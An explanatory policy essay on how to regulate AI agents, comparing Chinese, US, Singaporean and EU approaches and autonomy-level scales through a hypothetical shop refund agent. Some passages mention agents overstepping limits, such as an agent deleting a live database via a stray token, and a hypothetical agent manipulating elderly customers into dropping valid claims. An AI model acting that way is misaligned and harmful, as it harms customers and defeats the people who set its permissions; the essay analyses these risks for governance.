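In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gives a direct reason for treating agents separately, linking their "high autonomy and elevated permissions" to privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contrasts the Implementation Opinions with earlier Chinese regulation, which focused mainly on generative AI, model filing, content moderation and data compliance.

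The Chinese document, in a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, calls for tools to detect, interrupt and block agents' non-compliant behavior and to recover from it. Recovering from an agent's error can take more than correcting a chatbot's answer usually does. After a wrong payment, the shop has to get its money back as well as correct the message. The guidelines are also industrial policy. Tang (2026), in *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, reports that the three government bodies issued them to promote innovative development of agents, and the guidelines carry out a national plan for adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027.

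NIST also wants to encourage adoption. Its announcement combines work on agent security with the aim of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST invited comments on agent security and on how systems should identify and authorize agents. But its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises only "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards. For now, the initiative shows the shop which subjects to follow but doesn't impose any duties on it.

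The other documents also have little direct legal force, but voluntary guidance can still affect what companies do. For example, Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organizations to compare their agents with IMDA's recommendations and update their policies. China's guidelines are the most likely of the four to lead to binding rules, because they support mandatory standards for fields such as healthcare and transport. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the government also planned to speed up AI legislation in 2026. Just over two weeks before the guidelines appeared, Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents. They used the existing review of foreign investment and did not need a law on agents.

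In August 2026, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), published a checklist based on a July security guide from mainland China. It advises users to download agents from official sources, check that nobody has altered the installation files, and avoid agents with clearly unreasonable security risks. The checklist is also general guidance, but Hong Kong's privacy law still applies to the personal data an agent handles.

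The joint cyber guidance also argues against too much separation. The agencies advise organizations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a standalone discipline, because agents run on the same networks and face many of the same threats as other software. Existing frameworks can still include controls specific to agents. The shop's security team could check the refund agent's permissions without setting up a separate agent department, and a legislature could add duties for agents to an existing law.

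### Relabeling and obsolescence

If a law attached duties to agents, companies would have a reason to keep their software out of the category. Renaming the refund agent wouldn't work if the law defined agents by what they do, but changing the software slightly might. Suppose the law covered only systems that act without human approval. The shop could have an employee click "approve" on all 900 small refunds. At four seconds each, this would take one hour a day, while proper three-minute checks would take 45 hours. The shop would escape the law, and bad claims would be almost as likely to get through as before.

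Supporters of a separate category can reply that the law shouldn't exempt a system merely because someone clicks a button. The test could be whether a model chooses the steps leading to the payment, which the click doesn't change. If the shop replaced its agent with a fixed script to escape the law, it would also remove the unpredictable choice of steps that justified special rules. Such avoidance would do little harm, provided ordinary payment rules still covered the script.

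IMDA's approach also makes the label less important. It acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent" and recommends judging each use by factors such as access to sensitive data, the ability to change records and whether people can reverse the system's actions. Calling the refund agent a workflow would change none of these factors. This approach handles relabeling well, but it weakens the case for a separate category because the same factors can identify risks in a script that calls a model, even if nobody considers the script an agent.

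A category for agents could also become outdated quickly. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework 118 days after the first version and updated it again 16 days later. The new version, which used feedback from more than 60 companies, added coverage of risks from groups of agents and newer protocols for agents that make purchases, as well as advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. IMDA calls the framework a "living document", but few legislatures could revise a statute that quickly.

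The most useful requirements, however, change more slowly than the technology. Security engineers were limiting programs to the access they needed long before language models existed. A law could require companies to identify their agents, limit their permissions and be able to stop them, while leaving protocols and test methods to standards that specialists can update. This would work better than writing the design of today's agents into a statute, although companies would still need time to adjust when the standards changed.

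The category could also become too broad to be useful. If most AI products eventually take actions through tools, "AI agent" will cover nearly the same products as "AI system". Limits on payments and data access would still matter, perhaps more than now. But a separate law for agents would largely overlap with the general law on AI, and companies such as the shop would have to work out how to comply with both.

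## The case that existing rules for AI systems already cover agents

If a law for agents would largely repeat the general law on AI, a legislature could rely on the general law instead. Supporters of this approach argue that rules should follow what people use a system for and what harm it does, and that responsibility should stay with those who build and deploy it. An employer who rejects applicants unfairly does the same wrong whether it uses a scoring formula, a chatbot or an agent. The European Union is a good place to test the argument because its AI Act has no category for agents.

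### Rules about use and rules about technology

If a legislature had written a law for chatbots in 2023, the online shop might have escaped it by replacing its chatbot with the refund agent. A ban on misleading customers would have applied to both. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes the AI Act as technology-neutral because it applies to AI systems whatever their architecture. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, make a similar point about risk. An agent that helps decide on job applications can be biased or hard to explain, as can any other software that does the same work.

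The Act also places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the software. A tribunal in British Columbia reasoned in much the same way in the Air Canada case, which Hacker and Holweg recount. It rejected the airline's attempt to present its chatbot as a separate "agent" responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind European courts, but by the same reasoning the shop couldn't blame its refund agent.

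The Act's history counts partly against the argument. Its drafters designed it around systems with a known purpose, and legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models late in the process because such models have no single purpose to classify. A law based on use has therefore already needed one category based on technology, and the dispute is over whether it needs another for agents.

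### Classifying an agent step by step

On its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, the European Commission explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models also apply to agents. A company can work out what this means for a particular agent in four steps:

1. Check that the agent is an AI system. The Act's definition closely follows the OECD's, and the refund agent meets it because it infers its next step and can move money. The model alone would not qualify, but it becomes part of a system once a company adds components such as a user interface.
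2. Check the banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. An agent that saved money by wearing down confused elderly customers until they dropped valid claims could break the second of these bans if it caused significant harm, even if nobody had intended it to.
3. Check whether the intended use is high-risk. This can happen in two ways. The agent may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its use may appear in the Act's Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.
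4. Check whether the agent deals with people or generates content. If so, Article 50 of the Act requires its provider to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated content so that software can recognize it.

If steps 2 to 4 turn up nothing, the Act imposes no specific duties on the system. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group, according to its FAQ.

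The refund agent is an AI system that deals with customers, so Article 50 applies. Annex III covers some private services, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention shop refunds. The Act's requirements for risk management, logs and human oversight therefore don't apply to the refund agent, and the shop could raise the agent's payment limit from 100 to 5,000 euros without breaching them.

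If the agent pays too much, the shop bears the loss, so it already has a good reason to set a sensible limit. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer is in a weaker position, but EU consumer law protects them whatever software the shop uses.

### What agents have to disclose

The European Commission gave its most detailed reading of the Act's rules for agents on July 20, 2026, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, an agent able to interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The shop's customers should therefore learn, by the first message at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system acting for the shop. The agent's provider, the software company, must design it to do this.

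This duty applies even when a supervisor can step in. To remove it, an employee would have to properly review each reply and send it as the customer's main contact. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorization, the agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it.

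The rules on marking content apply only to content that people are meant to perceive. The refund agent's message to a customer is generated text, so it would probably need a machine-readable mark. Its request to the payment firm's software and its intermediate reasoning would not need one.

These guidelines changed how at least some experts would have advised companies. In April 2026, Hacker and Holweg wrote that an agent could email a restaurant without identifying itself, because the person reading the email would not be interacting with it directly. Three months later, the European Commission counted email as a form of interaction and listed making bookings and managing correspondence among the tasks in which an agent must identify itself.

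The Commission could therefore write instructions for agents without waiting for a new law, which supports the case for relying on the existing one. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Article 50 requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't mention identifying the person or company behind the system, so a court might decide that the Commission has asked for more than the Act requires.

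### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the shop needs 20 warehouse workers and receives 600 applications. The software company takes the model and scaffold from the refund agent and connects them to different tools. The new agent reads and scores the applications, rejects the weakest, and emails the rest to arrange interviews.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the use of AI to filter job applications. In its draft examples for employment, the European Commission classes software that filters and ranks candidates as high-risk, even when recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores strongly influence whom they consider. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't influence who gets the job.

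The provider might try to use this exemption by dividing the work among three agents, one to score applicants, one to write to them and one to schedule interviews. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would prevent this by counting agents as one system when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A scheduling tool would keep its exemption only if it were genuinely separate.

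Requiring an employee to approve each rejection wouldn't make this high-risk use low-risk either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. If the law covered only systems that act without human approval, providers could avoid it by adding an approval step.

The provider of the applicant agent will have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, design it for human oversight and register it in an EU database. However, these duties don't apply yet. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them by 16 months. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* describes a shorter delay for marking content. The resulting dates are:

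| Rules in the AI Act | Apply from | Refund agent | Applicant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and seven other practices | February 2, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Duties of general-purpose AI model providers | August 2, 2025 | Yes, for the model's developer | Yes, for the model's developer |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Yes | Yes, when it writes to applicants |
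| Marking generated content | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Probably, for its messages | Probably, for its messages |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes, but hardly relevant | Yes, but hardly relevant |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 | No | Yes |
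| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | No | No |

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. But the Act's most important protections for the job applicants are still a year away. Until then, the applicants have to rely mainly on anti-discrimination and data protection law.

Some of the high-risk duties may also be hard to apply to agents. Hacker and Holweg expect it to be difficult to record every step of an autonomous agent's decisions and to monitor agents that work quickly on many tasks at once. The worry about records seems exaggerated for an agent this simple, because its scaffold already has to store each tool call and result to keep the loop running. This record won't necessarily explain why the agent gave one applicant a low score, but that is also true of scoring software that isn't an agent.

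### The model inside the agent

The AI company that trained the model has duties of its own. Article 51 of the Act classifies some general-purpose AI models as having "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm that spreads through the many products built on them. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold using criteria in Annex XIII, and it notes that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A relatively small model could therefore qualify if it were exceptionally good at carrying out long tasks with tools.

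The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, applies these duties to agentic use. Signatories consider how well a model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, which tools it can access, how closely people oversee it and how it interacts with other AI systems. They test it with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use. The Code's suggested safeguards include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents involving them.

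These duties concern dangers such as large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so they would do little to prevent a wrong 64-euro refund. Even if a developer followed the Code carefully, the refund agent could still pay twice because the software company had built a faulty scaffold.

### Agents without a specific purpose

The refund agent and the applicant agent are easy to classify because each has one job, but many agents have several. Suppose the shop subscribes to a general office agent that reads email, edits spreadsheets and books travel, and a manager asks it to rank the 600 job applications. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as described in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The office agent's provider may never have mentioned hiring in any of these.

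Hacker and Holweg argue that a system isn't high-risk just because it is general-purpose. On their reading, the office agent is not high-risk when the shop buys it, but once the shop uses it for hiring, Article 25 makes the shop the provider of a high-risk system. They point out that this part of Article 25 would be redundant if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

The European Commission's draft guidelines put more responsibility on the original provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications. DLA Piper (2026) objects that this effectively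 creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and adds that many providers advertise uses in recruitment and human resources.

Under both readings, the high-risk rules cover the ranking of applicants, but the company responsible for compliance can differ. Under Hacker and Holweg's reading, an online shop would have to answer for the quality of the data used to train a model it did not develop. Article 25 gives new providers some rights to information, but legislators dropped the requirement that developers of general-purpose models supply it. Hacker and Holweg call compliance "almost impossible" in these circumstances and want to restore the developers' duty to cooperate. The Commission's draft puts the burden on a company that knows more about the product, but a provider might then have to meet the high-risk requirements for an office agent that most customers use to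 book trains.

The case is harder if nobody chooses the high-risk use. The manager might ask the office agent only to "deal with the inbox", and the agent might find job applications there, rank them and reply to the best ones. It would be hard to say the shop had changed the agent's purpose, since the manager never mentioned hiring. The Commission's test of foreseeable uses works better here, because a provider can expect a company's inbox to contain job applications. But if providers have to foresee everything a general agent might do with an inbox, intended purpose no longer limits the law's scope very much.

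### Doubts inside the EU

Members of the European Parliament have questioned whether the Act's definitions are sufficient. MLex's *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* reports that a lawmaker asked the Commission how it would regulate agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, replied to such questions with "preliminary observations". *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that MEP Sergey Lagodinsky then asked for clarification and warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

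The Act's wording gives some basis for this concern, because its examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and a bank transfer is not obviously any of these. Hacker and Holweg answer that the list is not exhaustive and that an agent's actions depend on text or numbers its model has already produced. Their answer is convincing for the refund agent, because its tool call is text and choosing to pay 64 euros is a decision in the ordinary sense.

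Virkkunen gave a fuller answer in April 2026, reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). She said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply. The word "mainly" leaves some uncertainty, but classifying agents as general-purpose AI systems has little effect. The Act gives these systems almost no duties beyond those of other AI systems, because the additional duties fall on the developers of models.

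The European Commission still calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is monitoring developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. A company that builds an agent today can rely on the text of the AI Act, but the Commission may change its view of what that text requires.

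### Competition law, contract law and general frameworks

Agents also come under laws that are not specific to AI. France's competition authority examined the market for agents in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. It also tested two agents to see how they recommend products and cite their sources. The authority studied the market for agents that complete purchases too, although these were not yet available in France when it issued the opinion.

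The authority is concerned with a kind of harm that the AI Act largely leaves to other laws. If most customers found kettles through three companies' agents, the online shop could lose much of its trade when one of them stopped recommending it. Competition authorities can investigate such dependence without a legal definition of an agent. The authority uses the term broadly, and its examples include writing emails and editing images. Its 84% figure therefore describes a market that includes many tools other bodies would call chatbots.

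Contract law is less settled. Suppose the refund agent promises a customer 240 euros, although the shop has limited its refunds to 100. Hacker and Holweg explain that private law can attribute an electronic agent's statements to the business that uses it, but the EU has no general rule for fully autonomous systems, and national rules on mistakes differ. They propose EU rules under which the promise would bind the shop unless the customer knew or should have known about the limit. Businesses could display an agent's authority with a color code for people and a matching electronic certificate for other software. They also want a list of transactions that no agent may conclude, such as selling a company's core assets.

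The G7 countries and NIST have also written general frameworks that apply to agents without treating them separately. Under the G7's 2023 code of conduct, developers of advanced AI systems should assess risks before and after release and report publicly on what their systems can and can't do. NIST's risk management framework, from the same year, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The shop could use it to put someone in charge of the refund agent, list the people its mistakes might affect, measure how often it pays wrongly and adjust the limit. Both frameworks show that general rules can fit agents, but following them is voluntary.

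### Risks that come from the scaffold

Some agents could do widespread harm without counting as high-risk under the Act. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. This use doesn't fit any of the high-risk categories. The model's developer has duties, but the company that builds the scaffold has no comparable ones. If the agent runs on a small model, the rules on systemic risk may not apply to anyone.

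Hacker and Holweg therefore consider a new category of "GPAI (general-purpose AI) agents" for widely reused agents such as this one. Regulating the agent once, where it is built, might be cheaper than making every customer assess it. But they see no great urgency for reform. The argument they find most persuasive is that the main risks come from the model, which the Act already regulates, and that an agent usually just applies the model's capabilities.

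That argument probably underestimates scaffolds. In the GPT-3.5 demonstration that Liu cites, a developer who tested only the model's first answers would have missed much of what the model could do in a loop. The Code's instruction to test models with realistic scaffolds reduces this problem, but a developer can't try every scaffold that other companies will build.

The EU's other laws give Hacker and Holweg a better argument. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 11, 2027, sets security requirements for software products and could cover much of the danger from the coding agent. Product liability law would let some of the people the agent harmed claim compensation. If these laws prove insufficient, the European Commission can add uses to Annex III without a full legislative procedure, and it has to review the list every year. However, it can add them only within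 the eight existing areas, so making automatic updates to private laptops a high-risk use would probably require the Parliament and the member states to amend the AI Act.

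## The case for grading agents by level of autonomy

Supporters of grading would place systems on a scale of autonomy and require more oversight at each higher level. How much a system does without supervision makes little difference under a law based on use, such as the AI Act, and under a separate law for agents it matters mainly for deciding whether a system is an agent. A single scale could cover a chatbot, a two-branch script and the refund agent, so nobody would have to decide exactly where agents begin.

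In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) warn that without such gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents. This would create needless barriers for harmless agents or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think periodic review may be enough for a system that does one automated task, but a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

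### The driving levels

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering association, sets out six levels. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, explains them roughly as follows:

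| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person |
| 1 | The person, with help with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The person, with help with both steering and speed |
| 3 | The car, but the person must take over when prompted, to keep the trip safe |
| 4 | The car, and nobody has to take over for safety, but it can't reach every destination by itself |
| 5 | The car, to any destination |

SAE's driving scale works largely because it covers one task. Driving means steering, braking and accelerating while watching the road, and the levels show how much of that the car does, from none at Level 0 to all at Level 5. SAE leaves out automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't take over the task.

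Each driving feature also has an "operational design domain", the conditions its developer designed it for, such as freeway traffic jams or one neighborhood in good weather. A Level 4 car can drive very well in one city but be unable to drive itself anywhere else. The levels also specify who must act when the car reaches its limits. At Level 2 the person must watch the road constantly, while at Level 3 they can wait until the car prompts them to take over.

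The refund agent has rough equivalents of all of these. It does one job, its domain is claims of up to 100 euros, and it hands larger claims to an employee. The general office agent that reads email, books travel and ends up ranking job applicants has no single task or obvious domain, and it is unclear when a person should take over. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to do so.

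A handover also requires the system to detect that a person is needed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a six-level scale by Mirsky on which an agent reaches Level 3 only if it can recognize that a situation exceeds its competence and transfer control to a person. The refund agent might not reach that level. Its scaffold catches a 240-euro claim by comparing two numbers, but if the model overlooks a note about a replacement kettle, nothing prompts an employee to step in.

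A car that gets into difficulty can usually pull over. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts the driving levels to companies' computer systems, treats rollback, or returning a system to an earlier stable state, as the equivalent. Rollback works well for a database with a recent backup but badly for a refund, because restoring the shop's records doesn't bring back the money.

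### Three scales for agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels most directly. Their scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and describes how far a system can act without its principal, the person or people it acts for. They add three other dimensions, each with its own levels:

- **Efficacy** is how much the agent can change its surroundings. It combines the size of the agent's effects with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, reached through people, or physical.
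- **Goal complexity** runs from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals that it generates itself.
- **Generality** runs from one specialty, such as a single game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four ratings into a profile. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy because it can change only the game, while Claude gets E.3. A Waymo driverless car gets A.4 and E.4 but scores lower on generality than ChatGPT-3.5. They therefore don't expect the autonomy level to measure danger by itself.

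Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and they illustrate five levels by giving one agent the same research request at each. A user acting as operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, does some of the work and can take over at any point. A consultant can comment on the plan and pause the agent, but the agent makes the changes. An approver only supplies a password or confirms the format of the report. An observer receives the finished report and, until then, can only read the logs or switch the agent off.

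The model and tools stay the same throughout the example, which supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make even a very capable agent check with its user before every action, so human control doesn't have to decrease as models improve.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn that idea into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do something but still need approval first. Reviewers rate what the system can do, from C1 (a tool that returns results when called) through C3 (a "junior operator") to C5 (a system that could run a whole operation). This rating caps the autonomy the company may allow, which has a separate scale from A1 to A5. The reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the autonomy by one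 level and assess the risk again. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

The company has applied this to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. The reviewers rated it C4 but allowed only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other advises oil field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company limits it to A2, where it can only give advice. This is because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that reviewers can use the procedure, but there is little evidence yet that it prevents accidents, because Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work.

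| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: independence from the principal | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | Zheng and colleagues: autonomy the organization allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No such level | No such level |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Operator: plans and directs the work | Does single tasks when a person calls it |
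| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Recommends actions that people carry out |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Consultant: gives advice and preferences | Carries out workflows under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Pursues goals within fixed limits; nobody supervises each step |
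| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Observer: reads logs and can switch the agent off | Makes and carries out decisions under policies set beforehand |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) chose 30 products for a survey of the market and required each to have at least "intermediate autonomy", which is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. It treated A.3 as equivalent to L2 on the scale based on user roles. The match is loose, since an A.3 system does most tasks alone and an L2 agent shares them with its user. A law that applied from "level 3" upward would cover different products depending on which scale the legislature meant.

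### Where the refund agent falls

| Scale | Level of the refund agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the principal | A.3 or A.4 | It settles most claims alone and needs an employee for the large ones, which fits A.3. It also does everything alone when a claim is within the limit, which fits A.4 |
| Role of the user | L4 for large refunds, close to L5 for small ones | An employee approves large refunds. A supervisor only watches the small ones and can pause the agent |
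| Autonomy the organization allows | A3, or A4 without the supervisor | Small refunds go out without approval, but under supervision and with a payment limit |

The choice between A.3 and A.4 has practical consequences, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring for A.4. Their other dimensions don't settle that choice. The refund agent has a simple goal and a narrow specialty, but its efficacy is hard to rate because a bank transfer neither moves physical objects nor passes through a human intermediary. It gets E.2 or E.3, depending on which environment seems closer.

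The scale of user roles is hard to apply here because someone has to decide who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, in this case the customer with the cracked kettle. The customer can send a photograph if the agent asks for one but can't approve a payment, change the agent's plan or switch it off. The L4 rating makes sense only if the shop's staff count as the user. The scale suits a personal assistant better, because the person who makes the request also controls the agent.

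The ExxonMobil procedure gives the shop the clearest instruction. The refund agent completes tasks that people have defined, so it probably rates C3, which caps it at A3. If the supervisor stopped watching the small refunds, the agent would be operating at A4, which the procedure forbids. But the cap is questionable. A two-branch script that uses a model to recognize damage reports would rate C1 or C2, so it could only give advice, even though a shop might safely let it pay 10-euro refunds unsupervised. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap.

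### Whether to allow the highest level

Mitchell and colleagues accept grading but argue that nobody should build agents at the top of the scale. Their lowest level is a model that has no effect on what the program does next, and their highest is a "fully autonomous" agent, which can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as efficiency and help for users, grew with autonomy, but so did the risks to privacy, safety and security.

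They draw the line at writing new code for security reasons. At the lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code could create a breach that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

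The best reply is that an agent's danger depends on what it can reach as well as on who controls it. Feng and colleagues think careful development of L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. They add that human involvement could sometimes make results worse, such as when the information is too complex for the user to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also oppose full autonomy, but make an exception for systems that are wholly contained, reliably aligned with human aims and significantly limited in capability. For example, an agent that writes and tests code all night on a computer with no network connection and no customer data can do very little harm.

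Mitchell and colleagues could answer that such an agent still operates within predefined constraints, so their argument doesn't apply to it. The disagreement is then about whether the constraints hold. The PocketOS deletion shows how they can fail, because one stray access token gave an agent in a testing area access to the live database. Isolation is a good answer to Mitchell and colleagues only if it covers credentials and network access, and if software enforces it.

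A ban would also need a better definition of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels classes any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, without mentioning constraints. The ban would therefore cover a coding assistant whose user approves every command, but not a refund agent with no supervisor and no payment limit, because the refund agent only calls existing tools. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy, but they mean AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which neither the coding assistant nor the refund agent does.

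The argument is strongest for decisions like the one in 1980, where a single error could be catastrophic and people had time to check. It doesn't show that a person needs to approve a 64-euro refund, and Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for that. They want people to keep some control, and a payment limit and a pause button might be enough for a shop.

### A scale or a change of structure

Osmond and Jego reject levels altogether because they regard adding a tool-calling loop as a change in structure rather than degree. In their view, a scale that includes both chatbots and agents hides this change.

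Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings lend the objection some support. The two researchers rate ChatGPT-3.5, which had no tools, at A.2 for autonomy because it could generate answers and solve problems within a conversation. A script that pays refunds for damaged goods does a single automated task, which is A.1. Judged by autonomy alone, the shop's chatbot would need closer oversight than the script, even though the script sends money. Their efficacy rating is supposed to correct for this, but a regulator who borrowed only the autonomy scale would lose that correction.

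Osmond and Jego also warn that a law defining agentic AI as Level 4 or 5 would exempt Level 3 agents that already have tools and run in a loop.

However, their own account of autonomy allows for degrees. They describe it as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's text and the function call. The shop can require confirmation for every call, only for payments above 100 euros, or for none, without changing the loop. A sensible rule could therefore use the loop and its tools to determine whether a system needs grading as an agent, and the confirmation steps to determine its level.

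The driving levels also combine a scale with a break. Between Levels 2 and 3 the person stops driving, and British law depends on a similar break. Under the proposals in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, when a car is using self-driving features that a regulator has authorized, the company that obtained the authorization is responsible for how the car drives, instead of the person in the driving seat. The Scottish Law Commission summarizes the regulator's task as deciding whether a feature meets "the legal threshold of self-driving" and whether it needs a person in charge. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Grading is useful for describing cars, but the law still needs a clear dividing line to decide who is responsible for a crash.

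*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface, applies this approach to liability for harm caused by agents. It proposes five levels. Liability falls mostly on users at the lower levels and shifts toward developers at Levels 4 and 5, where users have less control. This could give developers a reason to add approval steps and emergency stops, but it could also reward careless users. If the shop sent its supervisor home, the refund agent would become more autonomous, and the shop might escape some of the liability for the agent's later mistakes.

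Interface recognizes this problem and wants both sides to keep some responsibility. It also points out that cars in Britain need official authorization before they go on the road, while agents have no comparable check. A driver can rely on that approval, but a shop that buys an agent has to judge for itself whether the product is safe enough. When Interface published its brief in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so the law it took as a model had not been tested in practice.

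### Several tasks, one agent

The refund agent has at least three levels of autonomy. It looks up orders without supervision, pays small refunds under supervision and needs approval for large ones. A single rating would omit some of this. If the shop reported the highest level, every payment would get the oversight meant for a harmless order lookup. An average would be even less useful, because it would describe none of the agent's work.

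SAE avoids the problem by rating the feature in use rather than the car. A car might be at Level 3 in a freeway traffic jam and Level 1 on the next street. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends choosing an agent's level of autonomy for each class of task. It defines each level by the rights a system exercises without human involvement at the moment of action. Systems at every level can access data and draw inferences. Higher levels add the rights to use tools, then to act, then to delegate work to other agents.

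This suits the refund agent, because the shop can list its tasks in advance, but it is harder to apply to the office agent. A driver chooses when to switch on a feature, whereas a manager who asks an agent to deal with the inbox doesn't choose each task that comes up. Within a minute, the agent could move from deleting spam, where mistakes hardly matter, to rejecting a job applicant. The scaffold would have to detect the change and apply stricter rules before the agent sent the rejection. Limits on tools are more dependable here, since the shop could block the agent from writing to applicants regardless of how the software classified the task.

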